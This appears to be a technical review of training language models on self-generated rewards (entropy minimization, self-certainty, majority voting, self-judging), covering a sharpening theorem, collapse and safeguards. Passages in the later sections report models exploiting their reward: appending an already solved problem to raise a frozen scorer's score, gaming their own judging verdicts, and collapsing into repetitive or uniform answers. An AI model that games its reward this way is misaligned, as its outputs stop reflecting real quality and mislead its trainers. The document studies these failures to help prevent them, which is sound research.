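*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to lower a model's entropy. In EM-FT, the model answers unlabelled questions, and training reduces the entropy of its next-token predictions in those answers. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the update favours the first. EM-RL uses confidence as a reward for the whole answer, so training makes confident answers more probable. EM-INF makes the next-token probabilities less spread out while the model writes, without any training.

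EM-RL was used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics questions and another 7B model on 25,000 programming questions. On most tasks it was competitive with GRPO using an answer key, and it did better on one programming set and two mathematics sets. However, results on a validation set were used to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run. If that set was scored with an answer key, the method wasn't entirely free of labels.

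EM-INF is the most revealing of the three because it changes none of the model's weights, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Agarwal and colleagues say that it brought a 32B Qwen model up to the level of GPT-4o on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. They also found limits that fit the idea that minimizing entropy relies on existing abilities. It didn't help on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality, and it helped Llama-3.1-8B less than Qwen2.5 on mathematics.

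RENT, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, runs GRPO with the negative of the mean token entropy as the reward. They compared it with other rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 |
| Random | 52.8 |
| Correct format | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 55.5 |
| Majority voting | 55.9 |
| Low token entropy (RENT) | 57.7 |

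Random rewards account for about a third of RENT's gain. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, where it amounts to three problems out of 30. Like RENT's other results, these mostly measure how well a model adapts to the test questions themselves.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that replaces GRPO's correctness reward with self-certainty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems, with seven completions per problem, and tested it on separate questions.

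| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 |
| GRPO, after 10 steps | 75.8 | 59.6 |
| Intuitor, after 10 steps | 81.1 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, final | 82.6 | 63.6 |
| Intuitor, final | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Intuitor learned faster than GRPO at first, but its final scores were slightly below its scores at step 10, while GRPO kept improving. This would be expected if training on confidence quickly brings out abilities the model already has and then produces little further improvement.

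The programming results are harder to explain that way. After training on mathematics alone, Intuitor's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO's fell slightly to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that explaining a solution in more detail makes the rest of it more predictable, so rewarding confidence encourages the model to explain its work. In a separate run on programming problems, the model learned to write valid code, then began to reason in plain language before writing it. These results are the best evidence that rewarding confidence can change how a model works, not just how often it gives its most common answer. But the base model may already have reasoned this way occasionally, in which case training only made it do so more often.

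Gao and colleagues found that the order of entropy minimization and reinforcement learning matters. Minimizing entropy on one question raised the average score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 29.6% to 37.3%. Doing the same to SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, lowered its average from 44.1% to 39.1%. A model already trained against an answer key seems to gain nothing from more confidence. Reinforcement learning after entropy minimization, however, brought further gains. These runs are noisy, since scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds.

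Such gains may also arise because the base models saw the test problems during pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later version of the same work, uses a 7B model pretrained from scratch on text that excludes test problems and still finds substantial gains. Memorized test answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### The sharpening theorem

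He et al. argue that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution. They start from the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each completion's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the KL weight.

They work this out for majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to every completion whose final answer is the most common in its group, and 0 to the others. If the majority answer has probability $p$, one full round of training raises it to

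$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. An answer with probability 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which rise to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three rounds, so its probability rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

They prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same throughout and every update makes real progress towards that round's optimum. If each round reaches its optimum, the remaining distance to 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, while smaller updates take longer to converge.

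In a check on four problems, with 1,024 completions per step, the most common answer to each problem never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

Stability is less certain with the group of eight that most trainers use. If two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the less common one wins the vote outright in 17% of groups and ties in another 23%. Training would then sometimes reinforce the less common answer, which could overtake the initial favourite if their probabilities start close together.

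The theorem also assumes that the model from each round becomes the reference for the next. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the answer's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 and stop there. The choice of reference makes little difference at the usual $\beta$ of 0.001, because the factor is then $e^{1000}$ and the first optimum is already practically 1.

The one-round formula also applies to entropy rewards, with negative mean entropy as the reward, but He and colleagues only sketch a proof that repeated rounds concentrate the model on its most probable completion. The sketch works only if a more probable completion always earns a higher reward. Mean token entropy doesn't guarantee this, because an improbable completion can still have low entropy. He and colleagues leave self-certainty out of the sketch for a similar reason.

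An entropy reward amplifies what the model does confidently, which may not be what it does most often. Suppose a model uses one style of solution 10% of the time, with a mean entropy of 0.2, and another 90% of the time, with a mean entropy of 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round raises the rare style to 45%, and a second raises it to 86% if the entropies stay the same.

The formula is also limited as evidence about sharpening, because it holds for a correctness reward too. An answer key likewise only reweights completions that the model could already produce. With $\beta = 1$, it would raise the probability of a right answer from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.45 and 0.69. Majority voting would lower that probability if a wrong answer were more common. The correctness reward and the self-generated reward differ in which answers they make more likely, and a self-generated reward can favor a right answer only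 where the model's own preferences already do.

According to *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical result by Huang and colleagues shows that a model that rewards itself can only sharpen knowledge the base model covers, so its performance can't exceed the base model's pass@k.

### Training on one problem at a time

The formulas treat each question separately, but the same weights answer all of them, so training on one question can change the answers to others. To see how training affects both the chosen question and the others, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems from MATH500. The reward was the mean log-probability of a completion's tokens.

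They ran this separately on 25 randomly chosen problems, for 100 passes each, and tracked the answer under greedy decoding. On 22 problems, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening can correct a greedy answer because the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with plan X 55% of the time and plan Y 45%. Plan X leads to the right answer 40% of the time and plan Y 95%. The right answer has a total probability of about 65%, but greedy decoding starts with plan X and may well end up wrong. A reward for the majority answer would shift the model towards plan Y. On the two problems that He and colleagues saw corrected, the completion with the highest reward was usually right during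 training, so the model was already producing a good answer that training could reinforce.

This also helps interpret Intuitor's scores, which come from greedy decoding. Making the top token at every step more probable can't change a greedy answer, so training must have changed which tokens were most probable. That too can happen by reweighting solutions the model already had.

He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-reward completion was mostly wrong. They again trained on one problem at a time, but tested the model on two others. Both test answers went from wrong to right, even though the reward reinforced wrong answers to the training problem.

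That result is striking, but the two test problems were the same two that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly. He and colleagues therefore already knew that its confident completions on them tended to be right. The experiment shows that sharpening spreads from one question to another, but not that the spread usually helps. Testing on problems where the confident completions are wrong, or on the problem whose answer went from right to wrong, would show whether the same training can also make answers worse.

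In a slightly larger run, He and colleagues trained the model by majority vote on 32 problems for which the majority of 64 completions was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer didn't match the answer key on any of them, yet accuracy improved on two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The model can't have learned correct solutions from those votes. It more likely picked up something general, such as finishing its answers or committing to one line of reasoning.

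Another of their results doesn't fit the theorem. They trained two models by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without using the answers, and compared each trained model with the majority vote of the same model before training.

| Model | Majority vote of 1,024 completions, before training | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.1 |

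If every problem had kept its initial majority answer, training could not have raised pass@1 above the values in the first column. The gains are equivalent to about 3.5 and 5 extra problems, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, which violates the theorem's first assumption. He et al. conclude that the training improves the model's ability and lets it solve a broader range of problems. The training certainly did more than make the initial majority answers more frequent, but the right answers may already have been among the model's minority answers. In that case, the model could already find them and only learned to give them more often.

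### Sharpening on solved questions

He and colleagues don't study solved questions separately, so applying their argument to such questions is an inference. On a solved question, every completion has the majority answer. A majority-vote reward is therefore 1 for all of them, and the advantages are zero, as they are with a correctness reward. The theorem also implies that training would not change a model that always gives the majority answer, because the limiting model keeps the relative probabilities of all completions that share that answer.

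Other rewards based on agreement between answers have the same problem. EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), rewards each completion according to how many others in its group give an answer with the same meaning. On a solved question, all of them do, so every completion gets the same reward. EMPO also filters out questions whose answers vary too much or too little, which would normally exclude solved questions.

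A confidence reward can still favor some ways of reaching the answer over others. Suppose a model divides its completions evenly between two styles with mean entropies of 0.2 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the more confident style rise by a factor of $e^{(0.4-0.2)/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the even split becomes 88 to 12. With $\beta = 1$, the split would be only 55 to 45.

Checking against the answer key has already removed wrong answers, so training can't favour a mistake at first, whereas confidence training on unlabelled questions can.

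The protection doesn't extend to harder questions. The more confident style may be a compact one that works on short sums but fails on long ones. Even if the style is harmless, the single-problem runs suggest that sharpening spreads to other questions, which could make the model more confident where its most likely answer is wrong. The protection also doesn't last if the trainer samples new completions without checking them, because the model can begin to make confident mistakes on a question it solved at the start.

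Sharpening can also help on harder questions. Suppose both styles always work on short sums, but on long sums the confident one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 10%. A model that uses the two styles equally gets 35% of long sums right, and one that uses the confident style 88% of the time gets 54%. Accuracy rises by more than half on questions the model never trained on, although it has learned no new method. Sharpening could explain the chain-sum results only in a favourable case like this, where the style the model is more confident in on easy sums is also more reliable on hard ones.

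### What pass@1 and pass@8 can reveal

Pure sharpening of answers has a recognizable effect on the two measures. Take a made-up test in which every question has two possible answers and the majority answer starts at 0.60. The majority is right on two thirds of the questions and wrong on the rest. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds of majority voting change the results as follows:

| Round | Majority answer | pass@1 | pass@8 |
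|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 53% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 60% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 66% | 74% |

Pass@1 rises because most majorities are right, while pass@8 falls because the right answer becomes rare on questions where the majority is wrong. This pattern means the model has become more consistent but no longer finds some answers it could find before. If pass@1 rises and pass@8 hardly changes, as on GSM8K with DPO, the gain is probably in reliability.

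The main scores for RENT, Intuitor and one-shot entropy minimization measure the accuracy of single answers, sometimes averaged over several samples, so they can't show whether these methods widened or narrowed the range of problems a model can solve.

When both measures rise, as they did on chain sums with inverse entropy, training has done more than amplify the majority answer to each question. But a higher pass@8 doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 5%, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries rises from 8% to 34%, even though the original model could already solve the problem and had a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 512 tries.

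Larger values of $k$ therefore give a stricter test, and Miner stayed ahead of the untrained model at 512 samples. But they work less well for multiple-choice questions, where enough guesses will always include the right answer.

Even a strict test can't fully separate sharpening from new ability when a problem has many steps. Suppose a long sum has nine operations and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the sum in 0.2% of attempts, and its pass@8 is under 2%. If training raises the reliability of each operation to 80%, the model solves the sum in 13% of attempts and its pass@8 is 68%. This looks like a new ability if we measure whole problems, which the model almost never solved before, but like sharpening if we measure single operations, which it already got right half the time.

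## How self-generated rewards drift and degrade a model

Many models trained on their own confidence improve for a few dozen steps and then get worse. Some end up unable to answer a single test question. Researchers call this pattern, in which accuracy falls and stays down while the reward keeps rising, collapse.

A self-generated reward can fail in three ways. It can be wrong from the start, so that training favours worse answers. It can work at first but fail once the model finds text that scores well without being good, which is called exploitation or reward hacking. It can also shift during training, because the model being trained also produces the scores, and every update changes how it would score the same answer.

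Hiss and colleagues scored a stored set of completions once, before training, so the rewards in their solved-question experiments could not shift. The self-judge's large loss on GSM8K came mostly from a ranking that was wrong from the start. The model could exploit the rewards only in a limited way, because it couldn't submit new text for scoring. It could still exaggerate the traits that distinguished high-scoring completions, as the Llama model did when it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

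A trainer could tell these failures apart by having each checkpoint rescore the same stored answers. If the ranking of those answers changes between checkpoints, the signal is shifting. If the ranking holds and the original scorer gives new answers increasingly high scores while accuracy falls, the model is exploiting the signal. Accuracy that drops from the first steps suggests that the signal was wrong from the start. In most long experiments the model scores itself throughout, so shifting and exploitation happen together and are hard to separate.

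### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with an answer key and once with majority voting. At first, majority voting matched or beat the answer key on three competition sets. Then its accuracy fell, even as the completions increasingly agreed with each other. He et al. also varied four training settings for each of five self-generated rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

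In experiments by He and colleagues, many models fell almost to zero on what they call reward accuracy, the share of completions whose majority-vote reward matches the reward an answer key would give. Sharpening alone doesn't explain such a deep collapse. If training only made each question's initial majority answer more common, accuracy would level off at the share of questions whose majority answer was right.

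If all eight completions for a question are wrong and five share an answer, those five wrongly receive a reward of 1 and the other three correctly receive 0, so reward accuracy is 3/8. It reaches zero only if all eight give the same wrong answer. He and colleagues use a reward accuracy below 1% to mark when a model has collapsed. A value that low means that the model gives nearly unanimous answers that are nearly always wrong, even on questions it used to get right.

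A model can reach that state by giving the same answer to every question, which earns a perfect majority-vote reward. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025), in which self-training ended with identical outputs whatever the input. *Two is better than one* also reports experiments that rewarded each completion by the share of its group that gave the same answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K fell from 71.8% at step 120 to 0.0% at step 140. Its completions grew longer, while its final answers converged on one dominant value.

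Confidence rewards can also fail more gradually. Zhang and colleagues evaluated several models every 20 steps while rewarding self-certainty:

| Steps | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 77.8 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| 40 | 75.6 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 70.1 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
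| 80 | 67.0 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the pattern as a rise in performance followed by a fall below the untrained model. The 3B base model followed this pattern on MATH500, but on GSM8K the same model was still slightly above its starting score at step 80. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the first evaluation, as expected if the signal was wrong for it from the start. The mathematics model was still improving when the run ended, which they attribute to its stronger knowledge of the subject. This knowledge may let it reason well with less hesitation.

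The later losses came from worse reasoning, not formatting errors. In a separate count on MATH500 that accepted answers in any format, the 3B base model's correct answers fell from 289 at step 20 to 235 at step 40. Only two responses were still badly formatted at step 40.

In one published example, Qwen3-1.7B got a problem right after 40 steps of training on low token entropy but wrong after 80. The problem asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$, and the last step adds $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, $-13x + 3$, but kept checking until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps, it gave the right answer directly. After 80 steps, it incorrectly summed the same terms as $-5x$ and stopped without checking.

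Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to less frequent use of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", after which the model might reconsider. Over 80 steps of self-certainty training, the frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 0.054 to 0.034. But Qwen2.5-3B rarely used them even before training (0.007) and still declined, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

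Some reports of stable training may come from shorter runs. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, held its peak over two passes through 7,500 problems, or about 117 steps at 128 problems per step. Joarder and colleagues used the same reward for up to 340 steps, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 0% for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The 7B model had reached zero by step 100, while at step 160 the 1.5B model was down to 22.4% and the 3B model still scored 73.3%. Qwen3-1.7B-Base held up better, keeping about 81% of its best score after 200 steps. Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact timing could be partly due to chance.

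### Shortening and repetition

Different rewards change the text in different ways. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of a whole completion made answers very short. The incentive to shorten is strong because, at an average probability of 0.9 per token, halving a 100-token answer multiplies the reward by almost 200.

Averaging the reward over tokens removes the incentive to be brief but rewards padding. Both rewards of this type, low token entropy and high mean log-probability, led to repetition. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

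Zhao and colleagues found much the same with other models. Rewarding whole-sequence log-probability quickly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's answers and lowered its accuracy. Rewarding the per-token average made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers too long. Rewarding low token entropy had the most extreme result. After a few updates, the 1.5B model produced the same character over and over for every prompt. Its output was often repetitive before training, and the reward amplified that tendency. The 3B model did not have this problem at first. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level under the entropy reward as under self-certainty, but under the entropy reward it then declined steadily as the answers grew longer.

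The effect of rewarding self-certainty is harder to predict from its formula. It was among the slowest rewards to fail in the experiments by He and colleagues, but in those by Joarder and colleagues it cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's completions from about 990 tokens to about 100 within 60 steps, while entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats. Self-certainty is averaged over tokens, so it doesn't favour short answers in itself, but a short template can consist almost entirely of confident tokens, while real reasoning includes uncertain ones. The difference between the two studies probably comes from the model, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base declined slowly in both.

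On solved questions, a correctness check would catch most of this, though not a short template that gets easy sums right.

### When the scorer changes with the model

Freezing the scorer keeps it from shifting, but the model can still learn to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of Intuitor. In one, the original base model scored every answer, and in the other, the model in training scored its own. With the frozen scorer, the model learned around step 100 to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The version with the changing scorer remained stable.

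Updating the scorer along with the model may delay this kind of exploitation in some settings, but it isn't reliable protection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it prevents exploitation, though their own experience with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests otherwise. Even before training, that model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the original settings made this worse, even though the scorer was being updated. They got the run to work by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 answers per problem. The scorer also kept changing in the Intuitor runs by Joarder and colleagues, all of which lost accuracy.

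Training can also make confidence a worse guide to correctness. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and an answer key. Before training, the model generally gave its correct answers a higher probability per token than its wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a term that lowered entropy made this problem worse, while adding one that raised entropy reduced it. So a trainer who recomputes inverse entropy after every round may get a less informative ranking each time, even if an answer key supplies the main reward.

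Zhao and colleagues found a more encouraging result on MATH500, where self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in a model trained with Intuitor than in one trained with GRPO. The results don't directly conflict, because Zhao and colleagues used a different measure of confidence on a different model and compared two trained models with each other. Both results concern telling right answers from wrong ones. On solved questions, confidence must still identify the better of two correct answers, and that ability could change independently.

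Confidence rewards also reinforce themselves. Training makes a confident answer more confident, so the answer earns an even higher reward the next time. Miner's bonus instead shrinks as a hesitant answer becomes less hesitant, but Miner was still unstable without its cap.

### Judges trained on their own verdicts

The long experiments on confidence and voting provide little evidence about a model that ranks its own answers over many rounds. He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis, and Joarder and colleagues exclude language-model judges from theirs. Scores rose and answers grew longer over the two rounds of Self-Rewarding Language Models, but two rounds are too few to show a long-run trend.

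In the closest test, He and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged whether its own solutions were valid, and these verdicts served as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judging. Their accuracy then recovered to somewhat more than half, while the share of valid solutions kept rising. Final accuracy on new puzzles was well above that of a model rewarded for high log-probability.

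The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two judging prompts, a more detailed one that told it not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned version worked with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This supports the suspicion that the instructions given to a base model caused part of the self-judge's trouble on GSM8K.

Countdown is an unusually favourable task for a self-judge, because finding a solution may take many tries but checking one takes a single line of arithmetic. A model has no such check when it ranks correct answers to a question it can already solve.

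Another weakness of pairwise judging is that the average reward doesn't change if the answers get worse over repeated rounds, so the trainer gets no warning from it. Eight completions share 28 wins among 56 places in the comparisons, so their average win rate is always 0.5. If a judge that grades answers out of five became more generous, the trainer would see the average grade rise.

A self-judge's bias can push the model further each round even if the bias stays constant. Suppose the judge prefers terse answers and each round of training doubles the odds of a terse answer. If half of the answers start out terse, the share rises to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds. By then most comparisons are between two terse answers, and the judge may start choosing the terser one. If training also strengthens the judge's preference for terse answers, the drift could be faster.

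To detect drift, a trainer could keep the original judge and have both it and an outside judge that shares fewer of its biases compare new answers with old ones. Growing disagreement between the judges would be a warning. Accuracy on harder questions is still the better test, because both judges might favor answers with the same flaw.

### What the safeguards do

Trainers have several ways to limit these failures, but evidence from solved questions is uneven:

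| Safeguard | Result in other settings | Result on solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking correctness first | Answer-key training outlasted confidence rewards | Did not prevent the self-judge's loss on GSM8K |
| Capping the bonus | – | Miner crashed without its cap |
| Frozen scorer | Model exploited it near step 100 | Mixed results with stored answers |
| Outside judge | – | Raised GSM8K scores, with a larger model as judge |
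| KL limit | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps | A high $\beta$ rescued DPO on chain sums |
| Two rewards and a targeted KL penalty | Kept 89% or more of the best GSM8K score | Not tested |
| Small training set | No collapse with 128 problems or fewer | Not tested separately |
| Stopping early | Keeps the early gain, if there is one | Used, but not compared with longer runs |

Most entries in the last column come from Hiss and colleagues, who scored their answers once, so their results show whether a safeguard helps against a bad ranking or too strong an update, but not whether it prevents drift. Miner tests drift better because the model keeps writing new answers, and its own changing probabilities determine their rewards.

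**Correctness.** Checking answers once doesn't constrain what the model writes afterwards, so a trainer who samples new completions has to check those too.

How a trainer combines a correctness reward with a confidence reward also matters. Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from Intuitor and GRPO and scored 63.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% for GRPO alone. One pass with Intuitor followed by one with GRPO reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. That difference is only 14 of 500 problems, but it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that confidence training helps before reinforcement learning and hurts after it. Solved questions tend to accumulate late in training, when a confidence reward is less likely to help.

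He et al. found that an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 barely delayed collapse under majority voting and made training less stable. Their self-certainty run, by contrast, did not collapse with the penalty. Joarder et al. used the same weight, but their self-certainty runs on Qwen2.5 still collapsed.

The penalty may be more useful for protecting other skills. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B's scores on GSM8K and MATH500 hardly changed, but its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 15.3% to 8.1%. A trainer who tests only the trained task could miss that loss.

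Joarder and colleagues apply an extra penalty to the few tokens most likely to drive entropy down. For each token $i$ in a batch they compute

$$c_i = \big(\log\pi_i - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ is the advantage of its completion and the bars mark batch averages. The value is high for a token that is already probable and belongs to a well-rewarded completion, so training would make it more certain still. It is also high for an improbable token in a poorly rewarded completion. The 2% of tokens with the highest values pay a penalty for moving away from their probability in the model that sampled them.

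The method combines the targeted penalty with two rewards, self-certainty and agreement with the other answers in the group. The trainer standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, so that the one with the larger scale doesn't dominate. With both rewards but no targeted penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. With the penalty, it kept 88.9% of its best score at step 340, and the 3B model kept 95.2%. GRPO with an answer key kept about 98% on both models.

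On a solved question, all the answers agree, so self-certainty alone would determine how the completions rank. If one completion then gave a wrong answer, the agreement reward would immediately penalize it, but a correctness check would do so more reliably.

**Small datasets.** He and colleagues trained on random subsets of their problems for 600 steps each, with majority voting as the reward. Training stayed stable on subsets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on those of 512 or more. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

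They attribute this to the model's ability to fit a few problems without changing much else. At 32 problems per step, a model sees each problem 600 times in the smallest subset but only about once in the largest, which has 16,384 problems. It can learn to agree with itself on each problem separately in the small subset, but in the large one it can raise the reward quickly only by changing its general behaviour. Training on the smallest subset also moved the model about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as training on the subset of 512 did.

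A small dataset doesn't preserve variety, though. Jin and colleagues found that training with GRPO on fewer or more similar problems led to lower entropy, even though about 600 problems gave nearly the same accuracy as 17,000. The safe number could also differ for solved questions, because the reward and starting accuracy are different.

**Entropy limits.** Another option is to stop the model from becoming too certain. Jin and colleagues trained with a correctness reward and added a reward for higher entropy whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and finished higher than without the limit. Combining the limit with a reward for low entropy would make little sense, since the two would push entropy in opposite directions. The limit could suit a method that ranks stored completions once, where a loss of variety is only a side effect.

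**Update settings.** Some ordinary training settings can make a model collapse much sooner. With majority voting, He and colleagues saw collapse within 20 steps when they split each batch of 64 into single-problem updates, so that most updates used answers and rewards from an older version of the model. One update per batch was the most stable. Sampling more completions per question also led to earlier collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 completions and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass with eight or fewer. A larger group gives a more reliable vote but also reinforces the majority more strongly. Larger groups aren't harmful with every reward, since Zhao and colleagues raised Intuitor's MATH500 score from 61.2% to 64.4% by sampling 14 answers instead of seven.

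**Early stopping.** The simplest defence is to stop training when accuracy on held-out questions begins to fall. The reward can't show when that happens, because it usually keeps rising. A trainer also can't copy the stopping point from another model. Under settings that He et al. chose to bring on collapse quickly, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key, so a short trial run could help a trainer choose a base model.

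Solved questions make early stopping easier in one respect, because the trainer already has an answer key. The held-out set still needs harder questions, since scores on solved ones start near 100% and can't show whether the training helps. It should also include some solved questions, to check whether the model forgets how to answer them. If the signal is wrong from the start, as it was for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it is best not to train on it at all.
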